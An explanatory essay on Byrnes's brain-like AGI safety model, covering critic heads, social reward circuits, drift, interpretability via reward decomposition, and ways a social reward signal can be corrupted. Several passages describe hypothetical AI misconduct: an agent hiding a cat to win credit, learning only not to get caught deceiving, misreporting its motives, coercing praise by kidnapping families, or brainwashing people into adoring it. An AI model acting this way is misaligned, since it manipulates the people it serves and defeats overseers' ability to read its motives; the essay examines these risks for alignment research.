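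The label is the value a head should have output, according to the learning rule. In TD learning it is r + γV(sₜ₊₁), the innate signal plus the head's own discounted forecast for the next moment. So even a sweetness head learns partly from its own output. While someone is still walking to the kitchen, r is zero and the label is just the discounted forecast. But the person eventually tastes the sugar, and the innate signal then corrects the chain of forecasts.

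A head can match its labels perfectly and still mislead someone who reads its output as a description of the world. Suppose Rita sends ten letters of praise, eight sincere and two merely polite. The agent believes them all, so each letter produces a signal of 0.8. A head that outputs 0.8 for every letter has no error, although it is wrong about Rita's opinion for the two polite letters. More training would not help, because the learning rule compares the head's output only with the signal, not with Rita's actual opinion.

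The sympathy signal can go wrong in the same way because, as *Social drives 1* points out, it depends on how another person seems to be doing. The signal can miss real suffering if the agent isn't thinking about the sufferer, wrongly believes that the sufferer is fine, or concentrates on a deformity and stops seeing the sufferer as a person. It can also fire for things that cannot suffer. Byrnes gives teddy bears as an example, and he thinks LaMDA, the Google chatbot that the engineer Blake Lemoine tried to help, is another.

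### Upstream predictors and critic heads

Two kinds of learned predictor are involved in this process. An *upstream predictor* helps to produce the innate signal, whereas a critic head forecasts it:

concepts → upstream predictor → fixed circuit → innate signal → label for the critic head

The approval head and the upstream predictor both take the agent's concepts as input and learn from errors, but their mistakes have different effects. If the approval head outputs 0.3 and the signal turns out to be 0.8, the next update raises the head's output. If an upstream predictor wrongly registers Rita as pleased, the signal is wrong, and the head learns to predict that wrong signal. Retraining the head can't fix this because the error is in the signal it learns from.

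Byrnes still counts such a signal as a primary reward, meaning one that comes from an innate drive rather than the critic's forecast. In his model, any of the visceral predictors may help trigger it.

### Generalisation upstream and downstream of reward

Putting a learned predictor before the training signal makes errors harder to correct, so it needs some justification. *Reward Function Design* uses Byrnes's example of the unseen spider to justify it.

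Suppose the sight of a spider produces a signal of −1, and the critic has learned to forecast it. Someone then sees the spider crawl behind the sofa. The thought of a hidden spider shares many concepts with the sight of one, so the critic outputs perhaps −0.6. If only the sight of a spider can trigger the signal, the signal is now 0, and the error reduces the critic's output on later occasions. With a learning rate of 0.5, the output shrinks to −0.3 after one such occasion and to about −0.04 after four. Byrnes calls this generalisation *downstream* of the reward signal. The resemblance affects only the forecast, which the signal soon corrects.

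When generalisation happens *upstream* of the reward signal, the resemblance affects the signal itself. A short-term predictor that learned while spiders were in view also responds to the thought of a hidden spider, at 0.6 of its full strength. The Steering Subsystem receives no contrary evidence, so it uses this output and issues a real signal of −0.6. The critic's forecast is now correct, so the fear persists.

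Byrnes thinks the same arrangement lets people care about friends who are far away. It also lets a reward depend on having an idea as well as on acting on it. In his explanation of pride, a teenager whose friends like baggy jeans puts on a pair and briefly imagines the friends seeing them, which produces a weak version of the reward that their actual approval would bring. Nobody is looking at the jeans, so the reward comes from an imagined event. Byrnes says he wouldn't be surprised if some people imagined approval like this 10,000 times a day, though that number is a guess.

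The drawback is that the agent pursues many things that merely resemble what first triggered the reward. Byrnes suggests this could be an advantage, because an agent whose motives match its reward function too closely will also exploit that function's mistakes.

### Why a response to another's feelings should fade

*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (Millidge, 2023) argues that empathy is a by-product of generalisation. If so, none of these mechanisms would be needed. *Against empathy-by-default* (Byrnes, 2024) replies that such empathy comes from generalisation downstream of reward, so it should disappear for the same reason as the fear of the hidden spider.

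Byrnes compares tofu with feta. They look alike, and both can be picked up with a fork, but an adult's liking for one has no direct effect on their liking for the other. The world model has to distinguish them because they differ in taste and ingredients, so the critic can learn a separate value for each. The world model also has to distinguish "I am eating tofu" from "my friend Ahmed is eating tofu", because only the first leads to a taste and a full stomach.

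A critic with two weights shows what happens. Suppose it gives 0.4 to "somebody is eating tofu" and a further 0.6 to "and it is me". The agent's own meal scores 1, which is correct, while Ahmed's scores 0.4 and brings the agent no reward. Let the two take turns eating, with a learning rate of 0.5:

1. Ahmed eats. The forecast was 0.4 and the reward is 0, so the shared weight falls to 0.2.
2. The agent eats. The forecast is now 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 and the reward is 1, so each weight rises by 0.1, to 0.3 and 0.7.

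Each round cuts the shared weight by a quarter. After ten rounds it is about 0.02, and nearly all the value has moved to "and it is me". The agent still uses the same concept of tofu for both meals, but it now assigns almost no value to Ahmed's.

Byrnes argues that the overlap in meaning outlasts the overlap in motivation. He grants that a baby who likes hugs might for a time enjoy seeing someone else get one, and he thinks the overlap in meaning could be an ingredient of real social instincts. He claims only that this overlap can't sustain empathy unless some evolved mechanism stops the critic from correcting itself.

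A commenter objected that for a highly social animal the correction might never happen. A child whose parents are happy gets fed, and people who are kind to others usually benefit from it, so other people's welfare does predict one's own reward. Byrnes replied that people drop childhood rules once the rules stop applying. For example, he was not allowed to drive as a child, but he started without hesitation when he was old enough. Adolescents often care little about their parents' happiness even while they depend on them. The commenter answered that kindness, unlike not driving, remains beneficial in almost every setting, so a learner would have no reason to drop it.

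This could explain much of everyday kindness. But it predicts that people will stop caring in situations where they have learned that kindness brings them nothing, such as when the other person is far away and will never find out. Compassion for distant strangers is therefore a better test of the commenter's theory, which can explain it only by relying partly on habit.

Another objection is that adults still wince when they see someone punched in the stomach, despite a lifetime of learning that it doesn't hurt them. Byrnes answers that some predictors learn more slowly from false alarms than others. If a flash in the corner of the eye has a 2% chance of preceding a blow, tensing the stomach every time makes sense, because fifty needless flinches do less harm than one unprotected blow. He presumes that the brain therefore learns only weakly from needless flinches. He also estimates that the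 brain devotes about 10,000 times as many neurons to judging whether a thought is good or bad as to judging whether to cringe, so the valence critic should be much better at distinguishing similar cases.

This reply weakens the general claim that empathy fades quickly. Suppose each false alarm weakens the wince by 1% and a person sees one real punch a year. After fifty years, the wince would still have about 60% of its original strength, with no special mechanism to protect it. A comment on *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* notes that someone who saw such punches every day might stop cringing either because the response had been trained away or because they had learned to direct their attention elsewhere.

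### Pausing the learning rate

Byrnes proposes stopping the relevant predictors from learning when they would learn the wrong thing. With a learning rate of zero, a predictor still produces outputs but doesn't update on its errors.

According to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, imagination already works this way. In its account, the cortex learns its visual concepts while a person attends to what they are seeing. It uses the same concepts to picture an absent object, but with a learning rate of zero or nearly zero, so daydreams don't distort what it has learned about how things look.

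The circuit for compassion needs two such gates. One lets the predictor for the conspecific flag learn only when sight, sound, smell or touch indicates that somebody is there. The other lets the interoceptive concept finder learn only while the agent attends to its own body. Suppose the concept finder responds at 0.4 to the thought that Ahmed is happy, while the agent itself feels nothing in particular. Without the gate, the agent's own lack of pleasure would serve as the training target, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the response would fall to 0.36, then 0.32, and eventually toward zero. A closed gate stops this learning, so the response stays at 0.4 however often the agent thinks of Ahmed.

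*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) illustrates the effect with a thought experiment. An all-powerful being offers Byrnes a bubble tea for his spouse if he will press a button that vaporises a planet of happy aliens. The planet is too far away for anything there to affect him, and nobody will find out. He refuses, because merely thinking about the aliens' deaths triggers a real negative reward. He has never seen an alien, and his brainstem might not recognise one. But his predictors learned what suffering people are like from people who were present, and thinking about absent people did not make them unlearn it.

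Byrnes thinks the simpler plan of stopping all such learning after a certain age is too crude. An agent being trained not to mislead people may first learn not to get caught, because people get annoyed as soon as they notice a deception. Stopping at any later point would preserve the wrong lesson. The pauses have to depend on the situation, and the fixed circuitry has to detect the situation without using the concepts it is protecting.

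Nobody has shown that the brain pauses social learning in this way. The 2026 preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* lists brainstem control of learning rates among the ideas that neuroscience research supports. Byrnes conjectures that compassion involves such control, but he doesn't know the mechanism. The Steering Subsystem might set the error signal to zero, or it might control the learning rate separately, possibly with the neurotransmitter acetylcholine.

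One reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* doubted that innate instincts explain as much of morality as Byrnes thinks, because for most of history people lived beside slaves and saw them suffer every day without objecting. The reader thinks culture and deliberate reasoning taught people broader sympathies, which became real feelings with repeated exposure. The historical lack of objection is compatible with the circuit, which would respond weakly or in reverse to people who seemed unimportant or hostile. The learned sympathies are harder to reconcile with Byrnes's claim that desires fade when they stop predicting reward. He would have to say that something maintains the new sympathies, and approval from like-minded people is an obvious candidate.

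### Labels that confirm themselves

A pause protects correct and mistaken responses equally, and defer-to-predictor mode has the same weakness, because the predictor's output p then serves as its own label:

p ← p + α · (p − p) = p

An approval predictor that responds to every mention of Rita will stay that way, as will one that never responds. Neither mistake raises the training error, so a programmer who saw an error of zero could not tell whether the predictor was good.

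A changing situation helps only to a limited extent, because newer outputs correct older ones only by bringing them into agreement with the newer ones. If every thought in a chain produces 0.9, the chain will never correct itself, even if the right answer is 0.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* connects this to what the writer Scott Alexander called "trapped priors" in 2021. A person who is frightened by the very idea of spiders may meet thousands of harmless garden spiders without becoming any calmer. The predictor produces the arousal, and nothing in the brain registers that it was unwarranted. Byrnes says the predictor might still update, but this may require carefully designed exposure therapy.

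How long a mistaken response lasts depends on time-discounting, which *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning* leaves out of its toy model for simplicity. With a discount factor of 0.9, the label would be 0.9p instead of p. A learning rate of 0.1 would then lower the output by 1% a step, halving it in about 69 steps. Well-founded responses would decay as fast as mistaken ones, so the agent would gradually lose its concern for absent friends along with its fear of garden spiders. Discounting therefore would not correct the agent's mistakes.

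### How often a sensor has to intervene

Only information from outside the loop can correct such a predictor. An *anchor event* occurs when a fixed sensor provides this information independently of the agent's concepts. Byrnes describes the overrides in his toy model as a "sporadic 'injection of ground truth'", and a short calculation shows how much their frequency matters.

Let e be the error in a predictor's output, on a scale where a full response is 1. Anchor events happen on a share p of occasions, and each removes a fraction α of the error. On all other occasions the predictor supplies its own label and nothing changes. Suppose the error also grows by a small amount d at every step, because the agent's concepts or its surroundings are changing. On average, one step gives

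e ← (1 − pα) · e + d

With α = 0.1 and anchor events on 5% of steps, pα is 0.005. If d is zero, the error shrinks by 0.5% a step and halves in about 139 steps. If d is 0.001, the error settles where the two effects balance, at d/(pα) = 0.2. Anchor events are 20 steps apart on average. Each removes a tenth of the error, or 0.02, and the error grows back by the same amount before the next.

| Occasions with an anchor event | Steps to halve an error (no drift) | Lasting error (drift of 0.001 a step) |
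|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 139 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 693 | 1.0 |
| None | Never | Grows without limit |

The numbers are invented, but for any values, halving the frequency of anchor events doubles the lasting error. At a frequency of 1%, the error is as large as the full response, so the output is useless. Without anchor events, a drift of 0.001 per step produces an error that large after 1,000 steps. The error then keeps growing, although in a brain the neurons' maximum firing rate would eventually limit it.

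The average rate of anchor events can also hide a type of occasion that has none. Suppose half of an agent's social occasions are meetings, 10% of which include anchor events, and half are letters, which never do. The overall rate is 5%, but connections that only letters use will drift as if there were no anchor events. Corrections from meetings help with letters only if both depend on the same connections.

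An override is not always evidence about the world. In Byrnes's account of David Burns on the ladder, the fear stopped because his body could not stay alarmed indefinitely, so the override would have come at about the same time even if the ladder had been dangerous.

The anchor events in Byrnes's circuit correct each predictor separately. A face or a voice can correct the predictor for the conspecific flag, and the agent's own pleasure can correct the predictor that recognises pleasure. But no sensor detects whether Rita approves. Even with both predictors perfectly trained, an agent could misjudge her approval every time because its beliefs were wrong.

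The world model learns by predicting sensory input, which also corrects the agent's beliefs. If the agent thinks Rita likes him and she never returns his calls, he will probably change his mind, and the signal will change with it. This is probably the most important source of correction for approval. But it works only when Rita's opinion has consequences that the agent can observe, and he has to interpret them using the same concepts that misled him. He may also have a motive to avoid finding out what she thinks.

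### The gosling's mother

The calculation treats drift as fixed, but the agent's own learning can cause drift. A predictor takes its input from particular patterns in the world model. If those patterns change, the predictor may stop recognising what it was trained to recognise, even if the outside world hasn't changed.

A reader of *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* raised this problem about goslings. The reader thought three hours of training was too short for the predictor to learn the mother's calls and smell as well as her appearance, and noted that human parents keep loving children who change a great deal as they grow. More importantly, the rest of the gosling's brain continues to learn. If the brain's representations change and the predictor doesn't, the predictor's accuracy should slowly decline. The reader thought this would matter even more for a rapidly learning AGI, whose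 designers would want its concern for people to survive changes in how it understands the world.

Another reader answered that mother geese look much the same all their lives, so a gosling has nothing to update. That addresses changes in the mother's appearance, but not changes in the gosling's representation of her.

Byrnes was speculating about geese and did not mean the sketch to describe human families. He thought drift might not be a problem, since brains are less prone than artificial networks to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new learning overwrites old. But if representations do change a lot, he doubted that anything could fix the problem directly, because there is no independent ground truth to learn from. He considered a rule where a predictor that is more than 95% confident it is seeing the mother updates itself to be 100% confident. This might keep the predictor responding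 to her, or gradually make it respond to patterns in noise.

Both outcomes could happen in a simple example. Suppose the gosling's brain replaces 1% of the neurons that represent its mother each day, and the predictor's confidence is the share of the pattern that still matches. If the gosling sees her daily, the match is 99% each time and the rule restores it to 100%. After five days apart, the match is 95.1%, which is just enough for the rule to apply. After six days it is 94.1%, so the rule no longer applies and the predictor never recovers. If another goose happens to match at 96%, the rule will start training the predictor on the wrong bird, and no sensor will detect the mistake.

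Alternatively, Byrnes suggests that imprinting switches off when it stops working well, and the adolescent goose relies on something else, such as a preference for geese it knows well. That would avoid the problem in geese by giving up the original predictor, so it is less useful to anyone who wants a critic head to keep its meaning.

Neuroscientists have observed such gradual changes in mice and call them *representational drift*. Schoonover and colleagues (*Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, 2021) recorded how neurons responded to the same smells over several weeks. A simple classifier that could identify the smells from the first day's activity did little better than chance after 32 days. Daily exposure to a smell slowed the drift, but teaching the mice to fear a smell did not stabilise the response to it. A predictor that learned for three hours and then stopped learning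 would soon fail if its only input came from neurons like these.

*Self-healing codes* (Rule and O'Leary, 2022), a modelling study, found that a neuron reading a drifting population could keep its meaning without an outside error signal if the drift was gradual and many neurons carried overlapping information. The neuron could use the connections that still worked to retrain those that no longer did. This mechanism resembles the rule that Byrnes considered, which suggests that the rule need not go wrong. However, it can only preserve what a predictor already responds to, including anything the predictor has learned wrongly.

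An agent's concepts can also change in meaning, and redundancy would not fix this. Suppose a young agent has one concept, "she is pleased with me", connected to reward with a strength of 0.8. It later learns about politeness and replaces this concept with two, "she means it" and "she is being polite". Its earlier training doesn't determine which of the two should inherit the connection to reward. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes several ways an AGI might respond when a concept it values breaks down like this. It might form a new preference more or less at random, or come to dislike every option and do nothing. It might also build new concepts that start with no value, and become indifferent to what it used to care about.

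Byrnes thinks people cope better because they can consider a strange case from many angles and notice how each one feels, drawing on their innate social reactions each time. A reader suggested that language models such as Claude already do something similar when they reason about unfamiliar moral questions. In his post, Byrnes notes that even science-fiction questions are familiar to such models, because the internet is full of people's reactions to them. If his account of social instincts is right, the human method is also limited, because the reactions people consult come from predictors that learned from earlier concepts.

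## What a reading of a social head does and does not tell

An approval head can forecast its signal perfectly even when the signal is wrong about Rita. Someone trying to read the agent's motives may not mind, because a false belief that Rita is pleased can attract the agent as strongly as a true one. What this reader needs is a *legible* head, one whose reading lets an outsider infer correctly what the agent is drawn to. Three questions decide whether a head is legible:

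1. Does the head's name match what makes it fire?
2. Does its share of the total value show what drives the agent's choice?
3. Can an outsider tell whose approval or welfare is at stake?

### A simple form of interpretability

Byrnes argues for legible heads in section 9.6 of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He says that the Steering Subsystem, like an outsider, has to evaluate thoughts about paintings or tax law without understanding them. Thought assessors help by translating each thought into a few quantities that fixed circuits can use, such as how much sweetness to expect, and a programmer can read the same outputs. Each output line has a fixed place and function, so the sweetness output still forecasts sweetness after the agent has reorganised all the concepts that feed it.

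He calls this "ersatz interpretability". Real interpretability would let researchers look into any part of a learned model and understand what it is doing and why. Thought assessors only show what the designers chose in advance to track, such as whether a thought involves eating, or at least something the agent has learned to associate with eating.

As with the football fan, the heads would show which innate drive is behind a thought without anyone having to understand the thought or trace how it leads to reward. This would hold even if more than ten links separated the thought from the drive, as when an agent manages its own thinking in a certain way because this helps with brainstorming, which helps with something else, and so on. Behaviour is a poorer guide, since Byrnes thinks people can be extraverted for quite different innate reasons.

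The heads' outputs also affect what the agent does, so the agent can't change them for a plan without changing how attractive the plan is. It could, however, give a false account of its motives without acting any differently. Designers could add more heads just for monitoring, with no weight in the total. A reader of *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* pointed to OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, as a precedent because it had prediction heads used mostly for diagnosis.

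A reading shows what attracts the agent, which can differ from what the agent believes. Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, is confident that it would give him intense feelings, but the thought of taking it leaves him roughly neutral because his predictors learn little from reading about a drug. Similarly, an agent might know that a plan would anger people while its approval head stayed near zero. An outsider could correctly infer from that reading that people's anger doesn't deter the agent, but not that the plan is harmless. Byrnes says that trusting such a reading in a very powerful AGI amounts to solving *inner alignment*, the problem of getting an agent's learned evaluations to match the reward that trained them.

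### Does the name fit?

A hunger head forecasts the reward for eating when hungry, so it should respond to a menu if a meal usually follows. It may also learn odd connections, because in Byrnes's first approximation of the learning rule, whatever thought is active when the signal arrives gets the credit. A person who wins a prize may credit their lucky underwear, for example. Once one concept predicts the signal well, no error is left for the head to learn equally good alternatives from. An agent that has only eaten at its aunt's house may therefore respond to the house more than to the food. A few visits without a meal will correct that, because the sensors in its mouth and stomach don't depend on what it thinks of the house.

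Designers can also restrict what a head receives. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that precedes a shock and to feel sick at a taste that precedes vomiting, but they don't easily learn to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound. Byrnes suggests that the predictor for nausea may receive signals about taste but not sound. Someone reading such a predictor could rule out sounds as the cause of a high output.

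An approval head cannot have such narrow inputs, because people learn of others' good opinion through letters, rumours and late realisations. Its name is also less accurate. If Byrnes's circuit is right, the signal doesn't depend on what the other person is pleased about, and its sign reverses for enemies, so a high reading could mean that a rival is miserable.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* warns that emotion words never correspond perfectly to brainstem signals. Even "spider detector" is a loose name, because such a circuit might also respond to an extremely rare visual pattern that has nothing to do with spiders. If that pattern happened to occur alongside danger, evolution might have favoured that response too. The designers of an artificial agent would know the formula for its social signal because they would have written it, but they wouldn't know which of the agent's experiences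 satisfy the formula, since that depends on the agent's concepts.

### Does the largest share drive the choice?

Suppose a hungry agent is choosing between two restaurants. The hunger head outputs 0.9 for both. The approval head outputs 0.3 for the one the agent's friends recommended and 0.1 for the other. Hunger makes up 75% of the winning total, but the recommended restaurant wins only because its approval output is higher.

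*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* illustrates the same point with a reward component whose value is large but nearly the same for every action. The paper therefore measures a component's *influence* by how much the agent's best action changes when that component is removed from the total.

In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed comparing two actions head by head:

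Δᵢ(s, a, b) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, b)

Qᵢ(s, a) is head i's forecast for action a in situation s, so Δᵢ is the advantage of action a over action b according to that head. Suppose an agent can search for Ahmed's lost cat or stay at home. It has separate heads for approval and sympathy, and the differences in favour of searching are:

| Head | Difference |
|---|---|
| Approval | +0.4 |
| Sympathy | +0.3 |
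| Novelty | +0.1 |
| Food (it would miss dinner) | −0.2 |
| Effort | −0.3 |

The agent searches because the differences add up to 0.3. With many heads, such a list becomes hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a *minimal sufficient explanation*. It first lists the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages total 0.5, and approval and sympathy total 0.7. It then lists the smallest set of disadvantages that would outweigh those advantages if any one of them were removed. Without sympathy, the listed advantages would total only 0.4. Effort alone doesn't exceed that, but effort and food together do. The resulting explanation is "approval and sympathy outweigh effort and a missed dinner", which leaves out novelty.

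Removing one head at a time can miss a motive when another motive is enough to produce the same action. If the total penalty for searching were only 0.2, the agent would still go if either the approval head or the sympathy head were removed, but it would stay at home if both were removed.

These comparisons have already revealed unexpected influences on the choices of simple agents. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft. Besides rewards for landing and penalties for crashing, it received *shaping rewards* for things like slowing down and approaching the landing pad. Designers add such rewards to guide learning. Even close to the pad, the shaping rewards dominated the agent's choices and the crash penalty hardly mattered. A programmer who used praise as a teaching aid could check an approval head in the same way.

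An approval head is no worse than a hunger head on this question. A parent's unconditional approval might add 0.8 to the value of every career without affecting the choice among them, and we could see this from the differences between careers, as with the restaurants. But the comparison can only distinguish motives that have separate heads.

### Ahmed's happiness and Ahmed's good opinion

A social head that outputs one number for each thought can show that two reactions differ in strength, but it doesn't identify the person each reaction is about. This ambiguity is rare with a hunger head, because the taste receptors are on the agent's own tongue. In Byrnes's example, Jun tells someone that Xiu finds them cute. If Jun had named Fang instead, the news would consist of the same general kinds of data but could provoke a very different reaction. Designers can't remove the ambiguity by building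 a head for every person, because the agent will meet people they didn't anticipate.

The content of the motive is also uncertain. If one circuit produces both compassion ("I want Ahmed to feel pleasure") and the wish to be liked ("I want Ahmed to feel pleasure upon thinking about me"), the agent in the last example would have one social head with a difference of +0.7 instead of separate heads for approval and sympathy. The minimal explanation would then be "social reward outweighs effort", which is shorter but omits the distinction that matters most to Ahmed. An agent that wants him to be happy will help him when he isn't looking, while one that wants him to be happy with it might hide the cat to get credit for finding it.

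Further cases make the problem worse. In the simplified product for Byrnes's circuit, R = C × P × F × A, four quite different thoughts can produce the same reward (C is 1 throughout, and the numbers are invented):

| Who the agent is thinking of | P (their pleasure) | F (friendliness) | A (arousal) | R (reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supervisor who likes its report | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
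| An idol it imagines praising it | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| A fictional heroine who gets home safely | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| A chatbot that flatters it | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

The supervisor's case fits the head's name best, but the reading is high mainly because the meeting feels important, and an outsider might mistake the supervisor's mild satisfaction for delight. If imagining the idol's praise, which never happens, makes guitar practice attractive, an outsider who saw the high reading might look for a real listener when there is none.

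"Approval" is the wrong word in the heroine's case, because she doesn't know the agent exists and so can't approve of it. Her safe return also improves nobody's welfare. In the chatbot's case, an agent that gets the same reward from a chatbot as from people could just as well stop talking to people, so the outsider can't safely infer that it values people's good opinion and will protect its reputation.

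### Changing what the agent believes

Single readings can't separate these motives, but several readings of the same plan may. Suppose two agents both give the cat search a social reading of 0.7. Their programmers then change what each agent believes will follow. The table gives readings that one might expect if the agents had different motives:

| What the agent believes will happen | Mostly wants Ahmed to be happy | Mostly wants Ahmed to like it |
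|---|---|---|
| Ahmed gets the cat back and knows who found it | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ahmed gets the cat back and never learns who found it | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| The cat stays lost, but Ahmed is touched that the agent searched | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The same method could help with the chatbot. The programmers could tell the agent that the chatbot flatters everyone. If the reading then falls, the agent probably cared about being singled out. If the reading stays the same, the feeling of being admired is probably enough to produce it.

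If Byrnes is right about pride, an agent that wants to be liked could do a good deed anonymously and imagine Ahmed finding out. Its reading would then stay high in the second row, where the programmers expected a high reading to indicate compassion. The third row would help reveal the pride, because a proud agent should also find Ahmed's gratitude attractive when the cat stays lost.

Wording could also affect the reading, because a head evaluates a thought and the same outcome can be thought of in different ways. Byrnes suggests that some people would choose five lovely plates and ten ugly ones over the five lovely plates alone, because they get more plates. They might then choose five passable plates over the mixed set, because the average is better, and five lovely plates over five passable ones. Nobody has run this exact experiment, but he expects each comparison would draw attention to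 a different feature. Telling an agent that "Ahmed will never know" might make it think about recognition when it otherwise wouldn't.

An outsider could also try to trace which concepts feed the head. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had to do something similar because its agents learned to split their reward into channels that nobody had defined. In *Seaquest*, a game about a submarine, the researchers used *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect an output. One channel seemed to track refilling oxygen and the other shooting sharks. The researchers also had the submarine act on one channel at a time, and it stayed near the surface when it used the channel that mainly captured survival and rescuing divers. Programmers could similarly run a simulated copy of an agent on its social head alone and see whether it ever helped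 anyone anonymously. But the head's forecasts are for an agent with all its usual motives, so they might not cover what the copy does.

Saliency maps alone are weak evidence. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found that explanations based on them are often subjective and impossible to falsify. They tested such explanations in Atari games by working out what each one implied would happen if the game were changed, and concluded that the maps are better for exploring than for explaining. A map that highlighted Ahmed's smile would fit both compassion and the wish to be liked, so changing whom he smiles at would be more informative.

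In a brain-like agent the concepts have no labels, so the programmers must first find the ones they want to trace or change. They could find the concept of a cat by showing the agent cats and recording which patterns become active. Byrnes expects an agent's own intentions to be harder to find, because no set of pictures singles them out. The "with me" in "happy with me" may be hard to find for the same reason, although it is what separates approval from compassion.

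Knowing when an agent expects the reward would sometimes help show whether it wants a real person's good opinion or only imagined praise, which isn't tied to a particular time. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits the forecast for each reward component by time step. If most of an agent's expected approval falls on Tuesday afternoon, when its supervisor reads the report, the agent probably wants her good opinion.

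Designers could also add a monitoring head that predicts whether the other person will be paying attention to the agent, using eye contact or the sound of its name as ground truth. In the cat example, its reading should be high in the first and third rows and low in the second. This head would help most when people meet face to face. For letters and rumours, it would depend on learned concepts, as the approval head does.

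### Do separate values help people understand an agent?

Juozapaitis and colleagues demonstrated their method in case studies meant for specialists. The same research group also tested it on people who knew little about AI. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, recruited 124 participants, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it controlled a tank and chose what to attack. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted its choice, then saw what it did. One group saw no explanation. The others saw saliency maps, bars showing the value of each reward type for each action, or both. The six reward types included damage to an enemy fort and damage to a friendly one.

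At the end, the participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions. People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005), but those who saw only one did not. When the researchers compared everyone who had seen the bars with everyone who hadn't, the bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave a weaker result (p = 0.086).

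The bars seem to have been especially helpful for understanding the agent's motives. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen them. The bars were less reliable for predicting the agent's next move. At one decision, everyone who had seen only the bars guessed wrong, apparently because they didn't realise how much the agent's own health mattered. At three others, people with both explanations did worst and people with none did best. Those with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. More heads might make an agent harder to understand if people have to look at them all at once.

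The most relevant finding for a critic head came from an accident. The agent's bars predicted heavy penalties for damaging friendly forts, even for many attacks on enemies, although the trained agent seemed never to attack a friend when it had another option. It had learned its values while still making random moves to explore the game, and some of those moves had hit friends. The values were roughly right for the exploring agent but misleading about the one people were watching. Only eight participants pointed this out, and all eight had seen the bars. So separate values made the error visible, but most people didn't mention it. (The researchers hadn't asked about it directly, so others may have noticed without saying so.)

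Later studies tested more directly whether people can identify an agent's preferences. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), participants judged which of two reward components mattered more to agents playing Pacman or driving on a motorway. Seeing the separate values improved their answers in both settings. Adding video clips of the agent's behaviour brought no overall improvement, though the clips seemed to help in the driving task when the two components were nearly equal. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) used a similar question to compare showing people the separate values with showing them what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

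*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that such explanations may help laypeople understand an agent's objectives, but that turning them into something people can act on takes further steps. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model does part of the designer's job by reading the code of a reward function, splitting it into components and giving each a short name.

This transfers only partly to social heads, because the reward types in these studies had fixed definitions. When a bar was labelled "enemy fort destroyed", the game's code determined whether a fort had been destroyed. Participants had to compare the bars, but they didn't have to work out whose fort it was or whether the label was right. A language model that named the parts of Byrnes's circuit from its code could describe the formula accurately but couldn't determine whether the agent would apply it to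 a supervisor or a chatbot.

Fixed definitions also make errors easier to catch. Juozapaitis and colleagues noticed huge positive forecasts for rewards that could only be negative, such as the penalty for high speed, and traced them to the algorithm that updated the network. An approval forecast can be correct whether it is positive or negative, so its sign would not reveal a similar mistake.

Nobody seems to have run a closer test, which would give participants a social head's readings, leave them unsure whether the head's name was right, and ask them whether the agent would still help Ahmed if he never found out.

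## How a social signal can be corrupted and what might protect it

An approval head can be perfectly legible even when the agent does harm. For example, programmers might correctly infer from the head that a plan attracts the agent because the agent expects people to be pleased with it, but the plan may be to threaten people until they praise the agent.

A signal is corrupted when it fires, or stays silent, for reasons its designer would reject. Human social signals evolved and had no designer, so the test for them is whether a programmer who wanted to copy the signal would object to those reasons. Programmers could disagree about this, since some people think insects can suffer and would want a sympathy signal to respond to them.

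A fault can enter at five points on the way from another person to the signal:

| Where the fault enters | Approval | Sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| The outside cue | People praise the agent because they fear it | Someone fakes distress to get help |
| The belief | The agent talks itself into reading a cool letter as a warm one | The agent talks itself into thinking a sufferer is fine |
| Attention | The agent imagines admirers | The agent never thinks of the victim |
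| The friend-or-enemy sign | Critics come to seem like enemies, so annoying them feels good | A victim comes to seem like an enemy, so the suffering feels good |
| The link from concept to signal | The agent knows that someone is angry with it but has no reaction | The agent feels for a statue |

### Praise from frightened people

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gives an extreme example of a corrupted cue. If human feedback is part of the reward function, an AGI could kidnap people's families to force them to give positive feedback.

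Byrnes's circuit might be harder to corrupt in this way than a reward function that counts favourable ratings, because its signal depends on how the other person seems to the agent. A kidnapper whose victims praise him knows that they are terrified. If the concept of terror is active while he listens, the circuit should register displeasure.

That safeguard fails if the agent changes what people feel. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines a superintelligent AI that wants to be admired. It could brainwash people into adoring it, then modify their brains so they could feel more adulation than any human can now. The agent's beliefs about these people would be true, and the signal would be working as built. The designer would object only to how the agent obtained the approval, which the signal doesn't measure.

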